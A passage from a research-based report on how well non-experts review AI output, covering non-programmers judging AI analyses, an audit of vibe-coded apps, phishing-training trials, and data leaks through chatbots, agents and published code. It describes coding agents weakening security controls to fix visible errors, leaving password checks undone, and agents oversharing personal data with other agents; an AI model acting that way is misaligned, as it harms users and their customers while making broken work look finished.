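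Fawzy and colleagues write that people without formal training often can't reliably find errors in AI-generated code, even after an explicit warning. They cite Virk and Liu's *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. The task was data analysis, not security, but the participants were otherwise in much the same position as the shop owner. They knew the business and had to judge technical work they couldn't have done themselves.

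Virk and Liu first gave ten people eight analyses of a TV company's sales figures. The participants didn't see the code, only a plain-language account of what the AI had done and found. The researchers had corrected these accounts where necessary so that they matched the code, which real users can't count on. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes. The participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the top three earned a bonus equal to 75% of their basic pay.

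Even so, the participants found no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Only five of the ten participants noticed this, though doing so takes no technical knowledge. Most also missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, a basic consideration in marketing.

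The participants were better at noticing mistakes in what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out. For example, nobody identified the extra variables that the AI should have added to a sales forecast. This is a bad sign for security review, where the flaw is often a missing check. Some participants also objected to things that weren't wrong, but a false-alarm rate can't be calculated because every analysis had at least one flaw.

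In a follow-up with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu broke the accounts into separate steps. Eight of the nine people in one group noticed a price range problem like the one in the first survey. In the other group, where the accounts also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine did. Better presentation can therefore help non-experts notice fairly obvious flaws, but adding technical detail can distract them. The groups were too small to show how large either effect is.

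### What people publish

Jha and colleagues cite *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), an audit of publicly available applications. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Claude Code or Lovable, including only projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. From the 984 web applications that were live on the internet, they chose 200 at random and had several AI auditors search the code for vulnerabilities. Two of the researchers then checked each remaining candidate vulnerability by hand and kept it only if both agreed that an attacker could exploit it.

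They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated 65.77% of them critical or high severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability. Broken access control, the flaw in the shop portal, affected 64% of the applications, and injection affected 54%. Small applications had fewer flaws than large ones but more per line of code, so a simple app isn't necessarily safe.

The audit can't show how well non-programmers review code, because Deng and colleagues didn't measure the builders' skills. Some builders may have been professionals, and people who share their code publicly may differ from those who keep it private. The builders had also already decided to publish these applications, so 91.0% is the share that was flawed after whatever review they did. The share before review may have been higher.

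Deng and colleagues traced the vulnerabilities to eight ways in which building an application with an AI agent goes wrong:

| Failure mode | Share of vulnerabilities | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 55.5% | The code lacks a protection that the user never asked for but that any safe version needs |
| Demo-oriented design | 14.7% | The agent uses an insecure shortcut that is good enough for a demonstration |
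| Incomplete change propagation | 9.3% | The agent adds a protection in one place but not everywhere that needs it |
| Function-fix side effects | 8.4% | The agent fixes a visible error by weakening a security control |
| User-dependent security | 6.1% | Security depends on a step left to the user, who doesn't know about it |
| Forgotten obligations | 4.2% | The agent postpones a security task and never returns to it |
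| Hallucination | 1.1% | The code relies on a function or protection that doesn't exist |
| Insecure instructions | 0.8% | The user asks for something unsafe and the agent does it |

Security rules that the user's request leaves unstated cause more vulnerabilities than all other failure modes combined. A user who asks for a page that shows customer reviews probably won't specify that the page must treat each review as text and never as code. If the agent omits that protection, ordinary reviews still look right, but an attacker can submit a review containing code that runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page (cross-site scripting). The user would notice the omission only if they already knew the rule.

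With user-dependent security, the user causes the exposure without realizing it. In one case, an agent saved backups of an application's database in the project folder, where they would stay private only if the user excluded them when sharing the code. The user shared the whole folder in a public repository, including customers' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced developer would probably have known to exclude the backups, but nothing about the application suggested to someone who had never shared code before that any files should be left out.

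Insecure instructions are rare in the table partly because Deng and colleagues could count only those that survived in the project's files. In their example, the user told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed number of places, and then to publish the result. The agent did so, and anyone who read the code could recover the key. A user who doesn't know that such a cipher is useless can't catch the problem in review, because the code does what they asked for.

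A flaw can be very easy to understand and still leave the product looking finished. One of the applications let people sign in without ever checking their password. A simplified version of its sign-in code, written in JavaScript, would be:

```javascript
app.post('/sign-in', async (request, response) => {
  const user = await findUserByEmail(request.body.email)
  if (!user) return response.send('No such account')

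  // TODO: check the password
  startSession(user)
  response.redirect('/my-account')
})
```

The code looks up the account that matches the email address and opens it without checking the password. The page still asks for a password, and an owner who enters the right one gets in as expected, but anyone else who knows the owner's email address also gets in, whatever they type in the password box. The line beginning with "TODO" is a reminder the agent left for itself, which does nothing when the program runs. Deng and colleagues classify this as a forgotten obligation.

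This flaw is unusual because a non-programmer could find it by entering a wrong password on purpose. But they would have to think of trying to break in, and most people test an app by using it as intended. When a mistake stops the app from working, the builder notices and asks the agent to fix it, so the mistakes that remain are mainly ones that don't interfere with normal use. Deng and colleagues make this point about hallucinations, but it probably applies much more widely.

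A builder who does find a flaw may also stop too soon. The applications with any vulnerabilities had a median of six. Suppose the weak reviewer from the earlier example has a 15% chance of spotting each of them, independently of the others. This reviewer has a 62% chance of finding at least one, but only about a 1 in 88,000 chance of finding all six. Even a reviewer with a 70% chance of spotting each flaw would find all six only 12% of the time. A builder who finds one flaw and has the agent fix it may well feel more confident about an application that still has five.

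The same kind of flaw can affect many people's applications at once. CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, concerns sites generated by Lovable. Deng and colleagues write that the sites' databases had insufficient row-level security, the rules about who may read or change each record, so an attacker could get at users' data without logging in. The entry has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

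An application can look private even when these rules are missing. Its pages may show customers only their own orders because the code in the browser requests only those, but an attacker can bypass the pages and request everyone's orders directly from the database. To find the problem, the site's owner would have to know that the database needs its own rules, and then either read them or try such a request.

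Deng and colleagues advise users to ask for security explicitly and to treat generated applications as prototypes. They had agents repeat some of the original tasks and found that changing the prompt or the harness changed how often the vulnerabilities recurred. Users may therefore improve security more by what they request than by reviewing the result.

### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have directly measured how many security flaws non-programmers catch in AI-generated code. The experiments with code assistants tested people who could program, while Virk and Liu tested non-programmers on data analysis. The audit counted flaws but didn't identify who had looked for them. Fawzy and colleagues also report that nobody has directly measured how the gap between people's confidence and the quality of their AI-generated code varies with experience.

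Such a study wouldn't be very hard to run. Researchers could give people who have never programmed a set of small working applications, some with deliberately added flaws, and ask which ones they would publish. If participants rejected about 10% of the flawed applications, the researchers would need roughly 140 independent judgements of flawed applications to estimate that rate to within five percentage points.

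The result would depend a lot on which flaws the researchers planted. A non-programmer might do well with a login page that accepts any password, particularly if someone suggested trying a wrong one, but would probably do much worse with missing database rules. A single average could be misleading, so the researchers would need to report how often participants caught each kind of flaw. They should also ask participants how confident they are in each decision, since a person who publishes a flawed application with doubts is more likely to ask for help than one who feels sure it is safe.

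## Does training teach ordinary people to recognise attacks?

Researchers know much more about how well non-experts spot phishing than about how well they review code. Email filters let some attacks through, so organizations ask everyone with an inbox to spot the rest. A nurse or an accountant becomes a security reviewer, much as the shop owner did. Employers measure the results by sending simulated phishing emails, a kind of seeded fault, and recording who clicks the link.

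Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails with embedded training, in which anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. They also require a security course every year, often because a regulator or an insurer expects it. Phishing should be a favourable case for training, because people use email every day and can usually judge a message in seconds.

### A trial with 19,500 hospital employees

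In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organization. Over eight months in 2023, the organization sent more than 19,500 employees one simulated phishing email each per month, drawn from a set of ten. It randomly assigned them to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, either static or interactive, and either general or tailored to the email that had fooled them.

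The annual course made no visible difference. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year. Everyone had to take the course, so this comparison would miss a benefit that lasted all year without fading. But earlier studies found that people's scores on security quizzes fall back to their old level within about five months, so a lasting benefit seems unlikely.

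Embedded training helped a little. Averaged over the ten emails, about 12% of employees in the training groups clicked, compared with just under 14% in the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant, but it would do little to stop an attacker. If ten people receive an email and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 77% at the control group's rate and 72% at the training groups' rate.

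The choice of email mattered far more than the training, as this selection shows:

| Subject of the simulated email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, average of the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
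| Change to the dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Across all employees, the click rate ranged from 1.8% for the password email to 30.8% for the vacation email. An employer that sent the vacation email one month and the password email the next would see clicks fall by more than 90%, and without a control group it might credit its training for the drop. Many employees who avoided the early emails clicked on a later one. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the end.

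The effect is small partly because few people got much training. Only those who clicked saw the training pages, over half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24% of the sessions.

Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received interactive training but didn't finish it. The exercise may have taught them something, or people who finish voluntary exercises may already be more careful. Ho and colleagues see some evidence for the first explanation, because employees who finished a static page did no better than those who left it early, and careful people should have done better there too. But finishing a static page takes little more than a scroll and a click, while finishing the exercise means answering every question, so the exercise could select more strongly for careful people. A trial could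 settle this only if it got a random group of employees to finish the exercise.

### When training backfires

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study that ETH Zurich researchers ran with a large company. More than 14,000 employees each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of them saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half saw no training page.

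The half with training did worse, performing 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 in the other half. A specialist firm had designed the training page according to accepted guidelines, although nobody had to read it. A questionnaire at the end suggests that the page may have given people false assurance. Of the respondents who remembered it, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative, but false assurance is a danger in any weak review.

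The San Diego trial found a partly similar result. Among employees who received static pages, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. Ho and colleagues adjusted for earlier clicks, but only people who click repeatedly can complete several pages, so those who completed more may already have been easier to fool.

A warning at the top of the email worked much better than training. In the ETH study, employees who saw a short banner saying the email looked suspicious performed 998 dangerous actions, a third as many as an equally large group without banners. A longer banner that listed the reasons for suspicion did no significantly better. Banners would probably work less well in normal use, because the company put them only on simulated emails and some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. Even so, a filter that adds banners would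 spare employees the hardest part of the review, which is noticing that a message needs a second look.

### How one report can protect everyone

The company in the ETH study also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Most people seldom used it, and even the most active group, those who used computers for varied office work, reported only 22% of the simulated emails they received. But a company needs only one accurate report to start removing an email from everyone's inbox.

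Lain and colleagues estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports. In their data, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and at least 30% within half an hour. If people report independently, the chance of at least one report is therefore between 57% and 93% in the first five minutes, and at least 94% in the first half hour.

About 68% of the reports were correct, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. More than 21,000 people had the reporting button, but an automatic system sorted their reports, so the IT department had only about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. In the last five months, the reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns, made up of 28,830 emails.

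Reports of phishing emails don't always come in time to prevent all harm. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, examined 17 simulated emails that drew both clicks and reports at an American financial technology firm. For nine of them, the first report came before the first click. For the other eight, someone had already clicked, so in a real attack the firm could only have limited the damage.

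### The best case for training

Rozema and Davis also ran a randomized trial at the same firm, with 12,511 employees. Those who had taken one of two compulsory courses clicked slightly more often than those who hadn't (10.5% against 9.8%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The control group had only 462 people, so the true effect could plausibly range from a drop of two percentage points in the click rate to a rise of about 3.5. That range includes the small benefit found at UC San Diego Health, so the two trials don't conflict.

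According to *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), a poster by Rozema and Davis covering about 4,000 people, interactive training raised reporting of phishing emails by 37%. In the larger trial of 12,511 people, 9.9% of employees with interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the control group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) gives defenders of training better support. In this experiment, 4,554 employees each received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Among people who entered their login details at least once, 10 of 127 in the control group (7.9%) did so all three times, compared with 1 of 151 (0.7%) in the group with embedded training. The difference in percentages is large, but it is based on only eleven people who entered their details every time.

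Instead of lessons, a third group received an email, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. In that group, 1.5% fell for all three phishing emails, about the same share as with training. Lain, Jost and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a reminder, and that people fall for phishing mainly because they aren't paying attention, not because they don't know what to look for.

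The design of the training page people see after clicking may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns that a university ran between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email were about twice as likely as others to click on the next, mostly because of lasting differences between people. This tendency to click again largely disappeared after pages that used emotional or rule-of-thumb messages, or that explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails. It grew slightly after pages that marked up the clues in the email. But each page went with a different email, so these comparisons rest on only 17 cases, and everyone who clicked saw a page, so there were no clickers without one to compare them with.

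Researchers have also tried changing people's attitudes just before an attack. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (2026), Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues showed some staff at a Norwegian hospital a message about the conflict between their beliefs and their habits, then sent a simulated phishing email. Of the 32 people who saw the message, 44% clicked, compared with 65% of the 34 in the control group. With groups this small, the study's main test found no significant difference. The message also didn't teach staff to recognise attacks, so even a real effect would be weak evidence for training.

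Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies of security training and found that it raised knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimated effect on behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so training might have a worthwhile effect on what people do or none.

The trials probably understate the total effect of training. At UC San Diego Health and in the six-week experiment, the control groups had already taken their employer's regular courses, so researchers measured only the effect of additional training. Nobody compared these employees with people who had never heard of phishing. Staff also need some idea of what an attack looks like before they can report one. That is a good reason to tell everyone about phishing and remind them occasionally, but it doesn't justify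 relying on them to catch it.

### Can ignoring security advice be rational?

An employee who closes a training page after a few seconds may be making a sensible choice. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people ignore security advice because the effort of following it usually outweighs the harm it prevents. If H is the harm a victim suffers and Δp is how much the advice lowers the yearly chance of becoming a victim, the advice is worth following only when the value of the yearly effort is less than Δp × H.

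Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Someone on the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would earn that in less than three minutes, so even advice that prevented all phishing would be worth no more than that much of their time each year. If every adult online spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, or 265 times the losses. Since American banks generally refunded their customers, most people stood to save even less than 33 cents.

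These figures are 17 years old and describe average losses to consumers. A company can lose far more from one successful attack. Rozema and Davis cite an estimated loss of $100 million at the casino operator MGM Resorts. A company also pays for its employees' time, so a few minutes from each employee may be worthwhile for the company even when the employees gain nothing. But Herley's main complaint, that people who give security advice treat the user's time as free, applies equally to AI vendors that tell users to review everything.

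His argument only partly applies to the shop owner. It depends on attacks being rare, and he estimated that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. Flaws in vibe-coded applications are common, so a security review would be well worth the owner's time if the owner could find them. But customers would bear much of the harm from a leak, so an owner who counted only their own losses might rationally skip even an effective review.

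### Phishing without the spelling mistakes

People could once recognize many phishing emails by their poor grammar, misspellings and inconsistent formatting. AI tools have made these clues much less useful, according to *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025). *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, likewise describes emails that have fewer obvious errors and are harder to tell from routine messages. Staff who learned to look for bad spelling may now take good spelling as a sign that an email is safe.

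Another clue is that a message doesn't quite fit the recipient's life. In the user study reported in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people found AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious than samples of ordinary phishing. Seven of the ten AI-written emails they found most suspicious were poorly personalized, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. But attackers can also improve the personalization by using what people post on social media. *SoK* reports that AI can produce personalized phishing 96% faster than people can, and *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a field experiment in which about 7,700 recipients got AI-written emails tailored with the help of web searches.

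Rating emails in a study is different from clicking on them at work, but there is some evidence from workplaces. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside an organization were as effective as those written by communications professionals. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites research in which people who had fallen for earlier campaigns were two to three times more susceptible to AI-written phishing, even after awareness training.

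The trial by Rozema and Davis gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. They graded how hard their simulated emails were to spot, using a scale from NIST, the US standards agency, based on the number of visible clues in an email and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. An attacker who uses AI to remove errors and add plausible workplace details turns an easy email into a hard one, which might roughly double the number of clicks. This is an extrapolation, because Rozema and Davis didn't compare AI-written emails with others.

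Reviewers of AI-generated code are losing similar clues. Messy code can make a reader suspicious, but an AI system can write neat, well-explained code that omits an access check.

### From emails to AI outputs

The phishing trials suggest that a short course is not a reliable way to make people competent reviewers of AI output. A quiz at the end would measure what people know, but not how many flaws they catch at work. An organization that tests them by planting flaws needs to include some that are hard to spot. Rozema and Davis point out that employers can reach a target such as a 2% click rate by sending only easily spotted phishing emails, and a software team could likewise meet its target by planting only obvious flaws.

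Click rates understate how often people fall for the emails they open, because many recipients never open them. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails and opened about 35% in the campaigns that tracked opening. Very roughly, a third of the people who looked at an email fell for it. Someone who leaves an email unread avoids the attack without reviewing anything, but the shop owner has to decide whether to publish the portal.

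The two tasks also need different amounts of skill. Someone who doubts an email about the vacation policy can check it within minutes on the employer's own website or by phoning the personnel office. Finding a flaw in an application can take a specialist hours, and a non-expert may not know where to begin. If people fall for phishing mainly through inattention, a reminder can help because they already have most of the knowledge they need. It would do little for the shop owner, who lacks the knowledge to review an application.

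It is also easier to be cautious with email. Deleting a suspicious message usually does little harm, since the sender will probably write again if it was genuine. An owner who rejects a suspicious application, however, loses the whole portal or has to pay someone to examine it.

Training might work better for code than for phishing in two respects. People who write phishing emails are trying to deceive the reader and can change their methods once readers learn to recognize them. A missing access check in a model's code is usually not an attempt to deceive, so lessons about common mistakes could stay useful for longer. Flaws are also far more common among applications than phishing is among the emails in most inboxes, so reviewers should suffer less from the prevalence effect. These advantages don't apply to prompt injection, where an attacker is again trying to keep the user from noticing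 something.

The reporting button, the most successful use of employees in these studies, is hard to copy for AI-generated applications. It works because many people receive the same email and only one of them has to notice something wrong. The shop owner's portal is unique, so if the owner misses a flaw, there is no colleague to catch it. Reporting could still help when many applications share a flaw, as with the missing database rules in sites generated by Lovable. One owner, or a specialist they hired, could then alert the vendor to a problem that thousands of others would never have found.

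## Can users tell when an AI system is exposing confidential data?

Someone who falls for a phishing email gives information to an attacker. People can also expose confidential data with no attacker involved, simply by using an AI system for their work. They may paste the data into a chatbot or share a conversation that contains it, or an agent may send it somewhere while carrying out a task. What the user would have to notice is different in each case:

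| How the data gets out | What the user sees | What the user would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The user pastes it into an AI system | The text they are pasting | That the text is confidential, and what the provider may do with it |
| The system reveals it in an answer or a shared link | The conversation on their own screen | Who else can read it |
| An agent sends or publishes it | A draft, a summary or a finished product | What the agent included, and where it went |

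### What people paste into chatbots

For an early study, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users about what they disclosed and what they thought happened to it. Almost all took some precaution, such as leaving out names or giving false details, so they recognized that some information was sensitive. Many thought they had to give up some privacy to get useful answers.

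The participants knew much less about what happened to their messages. OpenAI used conversations to train its models unless the user opted out, and a model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them to other people. Only three participants mentioned this risk before the interviewers did. Eight thought OpenAI used their messages to judge how good ChatGPT's answers were, so they found it hard to imagine the text reappearing elsewhere. Fourteen didn't know they could opt out. In August 2023, the easiest opt-out setting to find also switched off the user's chat history, and no participant found the form that would have let them opt out and keep it.

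One participant considered GitHub Copilot safer than ChatGPT because "that's offline". Copilot appeared inside the code editor on the participant's own computer, but its model ran on a remote server.

A larger survey, *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps. The participants, 224 European workers who used ChatGPT, answered eleven true-or-false questions about how it handles data, apparently in early 2024. Their average score was 36%, which is worse than guessing, although they could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong. About 90% failed to recognize that OpenAI's privacy policy didn't guarantee to anonymize personal information. The question was slightly tricky, since the policy did mention anonymizing data as a possibility. But a worker who believes there is a guarantee may see no need to remove a customer's name.

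The best measurement of what people enter into chatbots at work comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), which surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. Of the 601 who used them at work, 29% said they didn't enter sensitive information and 22% said they always redacted it. The other 49% apparently entered it unredacted at least some of the time. These are self-reports from the summer of 2024. The true share could be higher, because people may not admit to entering sensitive information or may not notice that they have. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for advice about their depression may not think of this as sharing health data.

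More than 92% of people who used chatbots at work said they never entered passwords, passport numbers or bank details. But 54% of all the users didn't know that a provider could use their data to improve its models, and only 14% knew they could opt out.

### What a system reveals to other people

When an AI system reveals someone's data in an answer, that person usually isn't the one reading it. One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed recalled typing a classmate's name and seeing Copilot fill in the classmate's school ID number, which the classmate had no way of noticing. Nirschl and colleagues mention a 2023 software flaw that showed ChatGPT users' names, chat titles and banking details to other users. The people affected would have seen nothing wrong on their own screens.

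Shared links caused a similar problem in 2025. ChatGPT lets users create a web link to a conversation, for example to send to a colleague. OpenAI added a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable" to the sharing screen. According to a news report quoted in the mailing-list post *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (David, 2025), smaller, lighter text under the box explained that the conversation could then appear in search results.

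Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations. Some contained evaluations of job applicants, confessions of crimes or proprietary code, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*.

These users could read every word of their conversations and probably knew which parts were sensitive. They couldn't see that Google had listed the page, because nothing in the conversation changed when it did. The small text explained the risk, but only at the moment of sharing, when most people would have been thinking about the colleague they were sending the link to. To find out later, they would have had to search Google for their own conversation.

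A user who checked OpenAI's website might have been misled. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* reports that the site had apparently once described shared links as "not designed to show up in public search results". OpenAI at first defended the label on the checkbox as "sufficiently clear", then removed the option because it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

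### What an agent sends while it works

An agent can disclose information that the user never typed. In the survey by Grosse and Ebert, 24% of people who used chatbots at work had connected a chatbot to another program, such as their calendar or email.

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether people notice when an agent's draft discloses too much. The researchers asked 300 Americans to write a message for one of six situations, such as answering their mother's question about work, and then to compare it with an agent's draft. They had chosen the drafts because each leaked something, such as the employer's confidential plans. They didn't mention privacy until participants had said which version they preferred, and then asked them to rate how harmful each disclosure would be.

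On average, participants' own messages included 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. The versions they preferred included 55.0% of those details if "both look good" counts as accepting the agent's draft, or 38.4% without those answers. Many participants therefore accepted disclosures that they considered harmful once someone pointed them out.

About 52% of participants preferred their own message to the agent's draft, but only 28% of all participants did so because they had spotted the leak. Others disliked things like the agent's tone, so the 52% figure overstates how well people recognized leaks. The study included no harmless drafts, so it could not measure how often people would see a leak where there was none.

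Participants also didn't always know what was confidential. In their own messages, those playing a book editor included 23% of the details that the researchers had labelled as sensitive, but only 2% of the details that the participants themselves considered harmful to share. One realized only afterwards that a book's release date could matter to its marketing campaign. A real editor would probably have known this, though a new employee might not.

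Users can at least read a draft message, but agents that browse the web also disclose information through their clicks, scrolling and navigation, according to *SPILLage* (2026). If an agent booking a hotel reads the user's email and searches for rooms near a particular cancer clinic, the booking site could infer an illness even if the reservation doesn't mention one. In the paper's experiments, instructing agents not to overshare didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

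AI agents may leak more data when they communicate with each other than when they communicate with people. In 3,464 test interactions, *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) found that the odds of a model leaking personal data were 3.7 times as high when the prompt presented the recipient as an AI agent rather than a person. The leak rate rose by 24 percentage points in healthcare and about 20 in finance. A user who checks only the final result wouldn't see the exchanges between agents.

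### Secrets in published code

Coding agents can also publish passwords and access keys along with the code they write. A widely repeated statistic from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) is that 3.2% of public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted a commit as made with Claude Code if it listed Claude Code as a co-author.

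Secrets in Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December the rate had fallen to 13, about the same as the human rate. Claude Code commits were also roughly twice as long as other commits for much of the year, so the number of secrets per line of code may never have differed much.

The published figures aren't entirely consistent either. GitGuardian describes 1.5% as the share of commits that contain a secret. But dividing its total of 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%, which suggests that the figure is the number of secrets per 100 commits. A commit containing ten keys would then count ten times. And 3.2% can't be the average for the year if the worst month was 3.1%, unless GitGuardian calculated the two numbers differently. It seems safe to conclude that Claude Code commits leaked more secrets in mid-2025,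 but the figures don't establish that they still do.

GitGuardian argues that leaked secrets ultimately reflect human decisions because developers control what they publish. But people can only decide to leave out a key if they know it is there, and GitGuardian didn't measure the skill of the people who made the commits.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Users who follow popular setup guides put their access keys in these files. A beginner may know that the key is secret, but not that publishing the project will publish the file too. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes even less obvious leaks in add-ons for AI agents. For example, a program may print a key while it runs, and the printed text then becomes part of the model's input. Existing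 secret scanners don't cover this kind of leak.

Users who discover a leak also need to know what to do. Deleting a leaked key from a file doesn't help if someone has already copied it, so the owner has to cancel the key with the service that issued it. Many owners evidently don't do this. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

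### How Anthropic published its own source code

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, even though its staff are software experts and presumably knew that the code was confidential. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, normally in a compressed form that is hard for people to read. Version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original.

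*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) reports that this source map contained all of the original code, about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. The security researcher Chaofan Shou discovered it on March 31. Within hours, people had copied the code to multiple GitHub repositories (InfoQ, *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, 2026).

Xie traces the leak to a missing or incomplete list of files to leave out of the package. A known bug in Bun, which generated the source map, made the problem worse. The program's own code had nothing wrong with it, so a reviewer could have read every line without finding the problem. A search for passwords and keys wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the confidential material was the code itself. Someone would have had to inspect the finished package. npm has a command that previews a package's contents, and a 59.8-megabyte source map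 would have been hard to miss in the list.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed "human error" and said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Xie presents the leak as a failure of vibe coding, partly because the head of Claude Code's development had said that the tool wrote all his contributions. His statement doesn't show that AI wrote the packaging rules, or that nobody reviewed them. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*, Anthropic had already fixed a similar exposure in 2025, so knowing about the danger wasn't enough to prevent the leak.

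### Is "do not enter confidential data" a useful rule?

In most of these cases, users could probably tell that the information was sensitive but didn't know where it would go. The experiment with agents' drafts is a partial exception, because participants knew who would receive the message and still overlooked the sensitive information in it.

Many employers tell staff not to enter confidential data into AI systems. This rule relies on staff recognizing sensitive information, which people do reasonably well for passwords and bank details but less well for something like a book's release date. Removing the sensitive parts can also be difficult. Nirschl and colleagues give a fictional example of a prompt that contains a patient's name, date of birth, admission date and diagnosis. An employee who deleted only the name might think the prompt was anonymous, but someone with access to hospital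 records could easily identify the patient.

Some employees knowingly break their employer's rules on using AI. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, warned that staff often use chatbots on their own initiative and against agreements with their employer. In one case reported to the authority, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, an employee of a medical practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot despite instructions not to. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, and nearly half admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, TechInformed reports. That figure covers all kinds of policy violations, so it doesn't show how many workers uploaded confidential data.

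Policies on AI use seem to teach people little about where data goes. In the survey by Nirschl and colleagues, workers whose employers had such policies answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly. The reported correlation implies that they scored about five percentage points higher than other workers, or roughly half a question out of eleven. The policies may not have caused even this difference, since employers who care about privacy may have better-informed staff anyway. The survey didn't measure whether policies reduced the amount of confidential data people entered.

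An employee can also follow the rule against entering confidential data into AI systems and still cause a leak. An employee who connects an agent to their email hasn't entered anything confidential, but the agent can read every message. A beginner who puts an access key in a configuration file, as the setup guide recommends, may never have pasted it into a chatbot. Anthropic's leak didn't depend on anyone entering such data either.

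A rule about where data can go would be easier to follow. For example, an employer could allow customer records in the company's ChatGPT account but forbid them in personal accounts, shared links and public code. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business plans by default, and an employer can check the contract much more easily than each employee can. Employees would then mainly need to know which account they were using.

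That wouldn't be enough for agents, because the user may never learn which sites or other agents received the data. The employer would have to limit what the agent can read. This needn't make the agent less useful. In the *SPILLage* experiments, removing irrelevant information before the agent started a task raised its success rate by up to 17.9%.

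## Do approval prompts fail for lack of skill or lack of attention?

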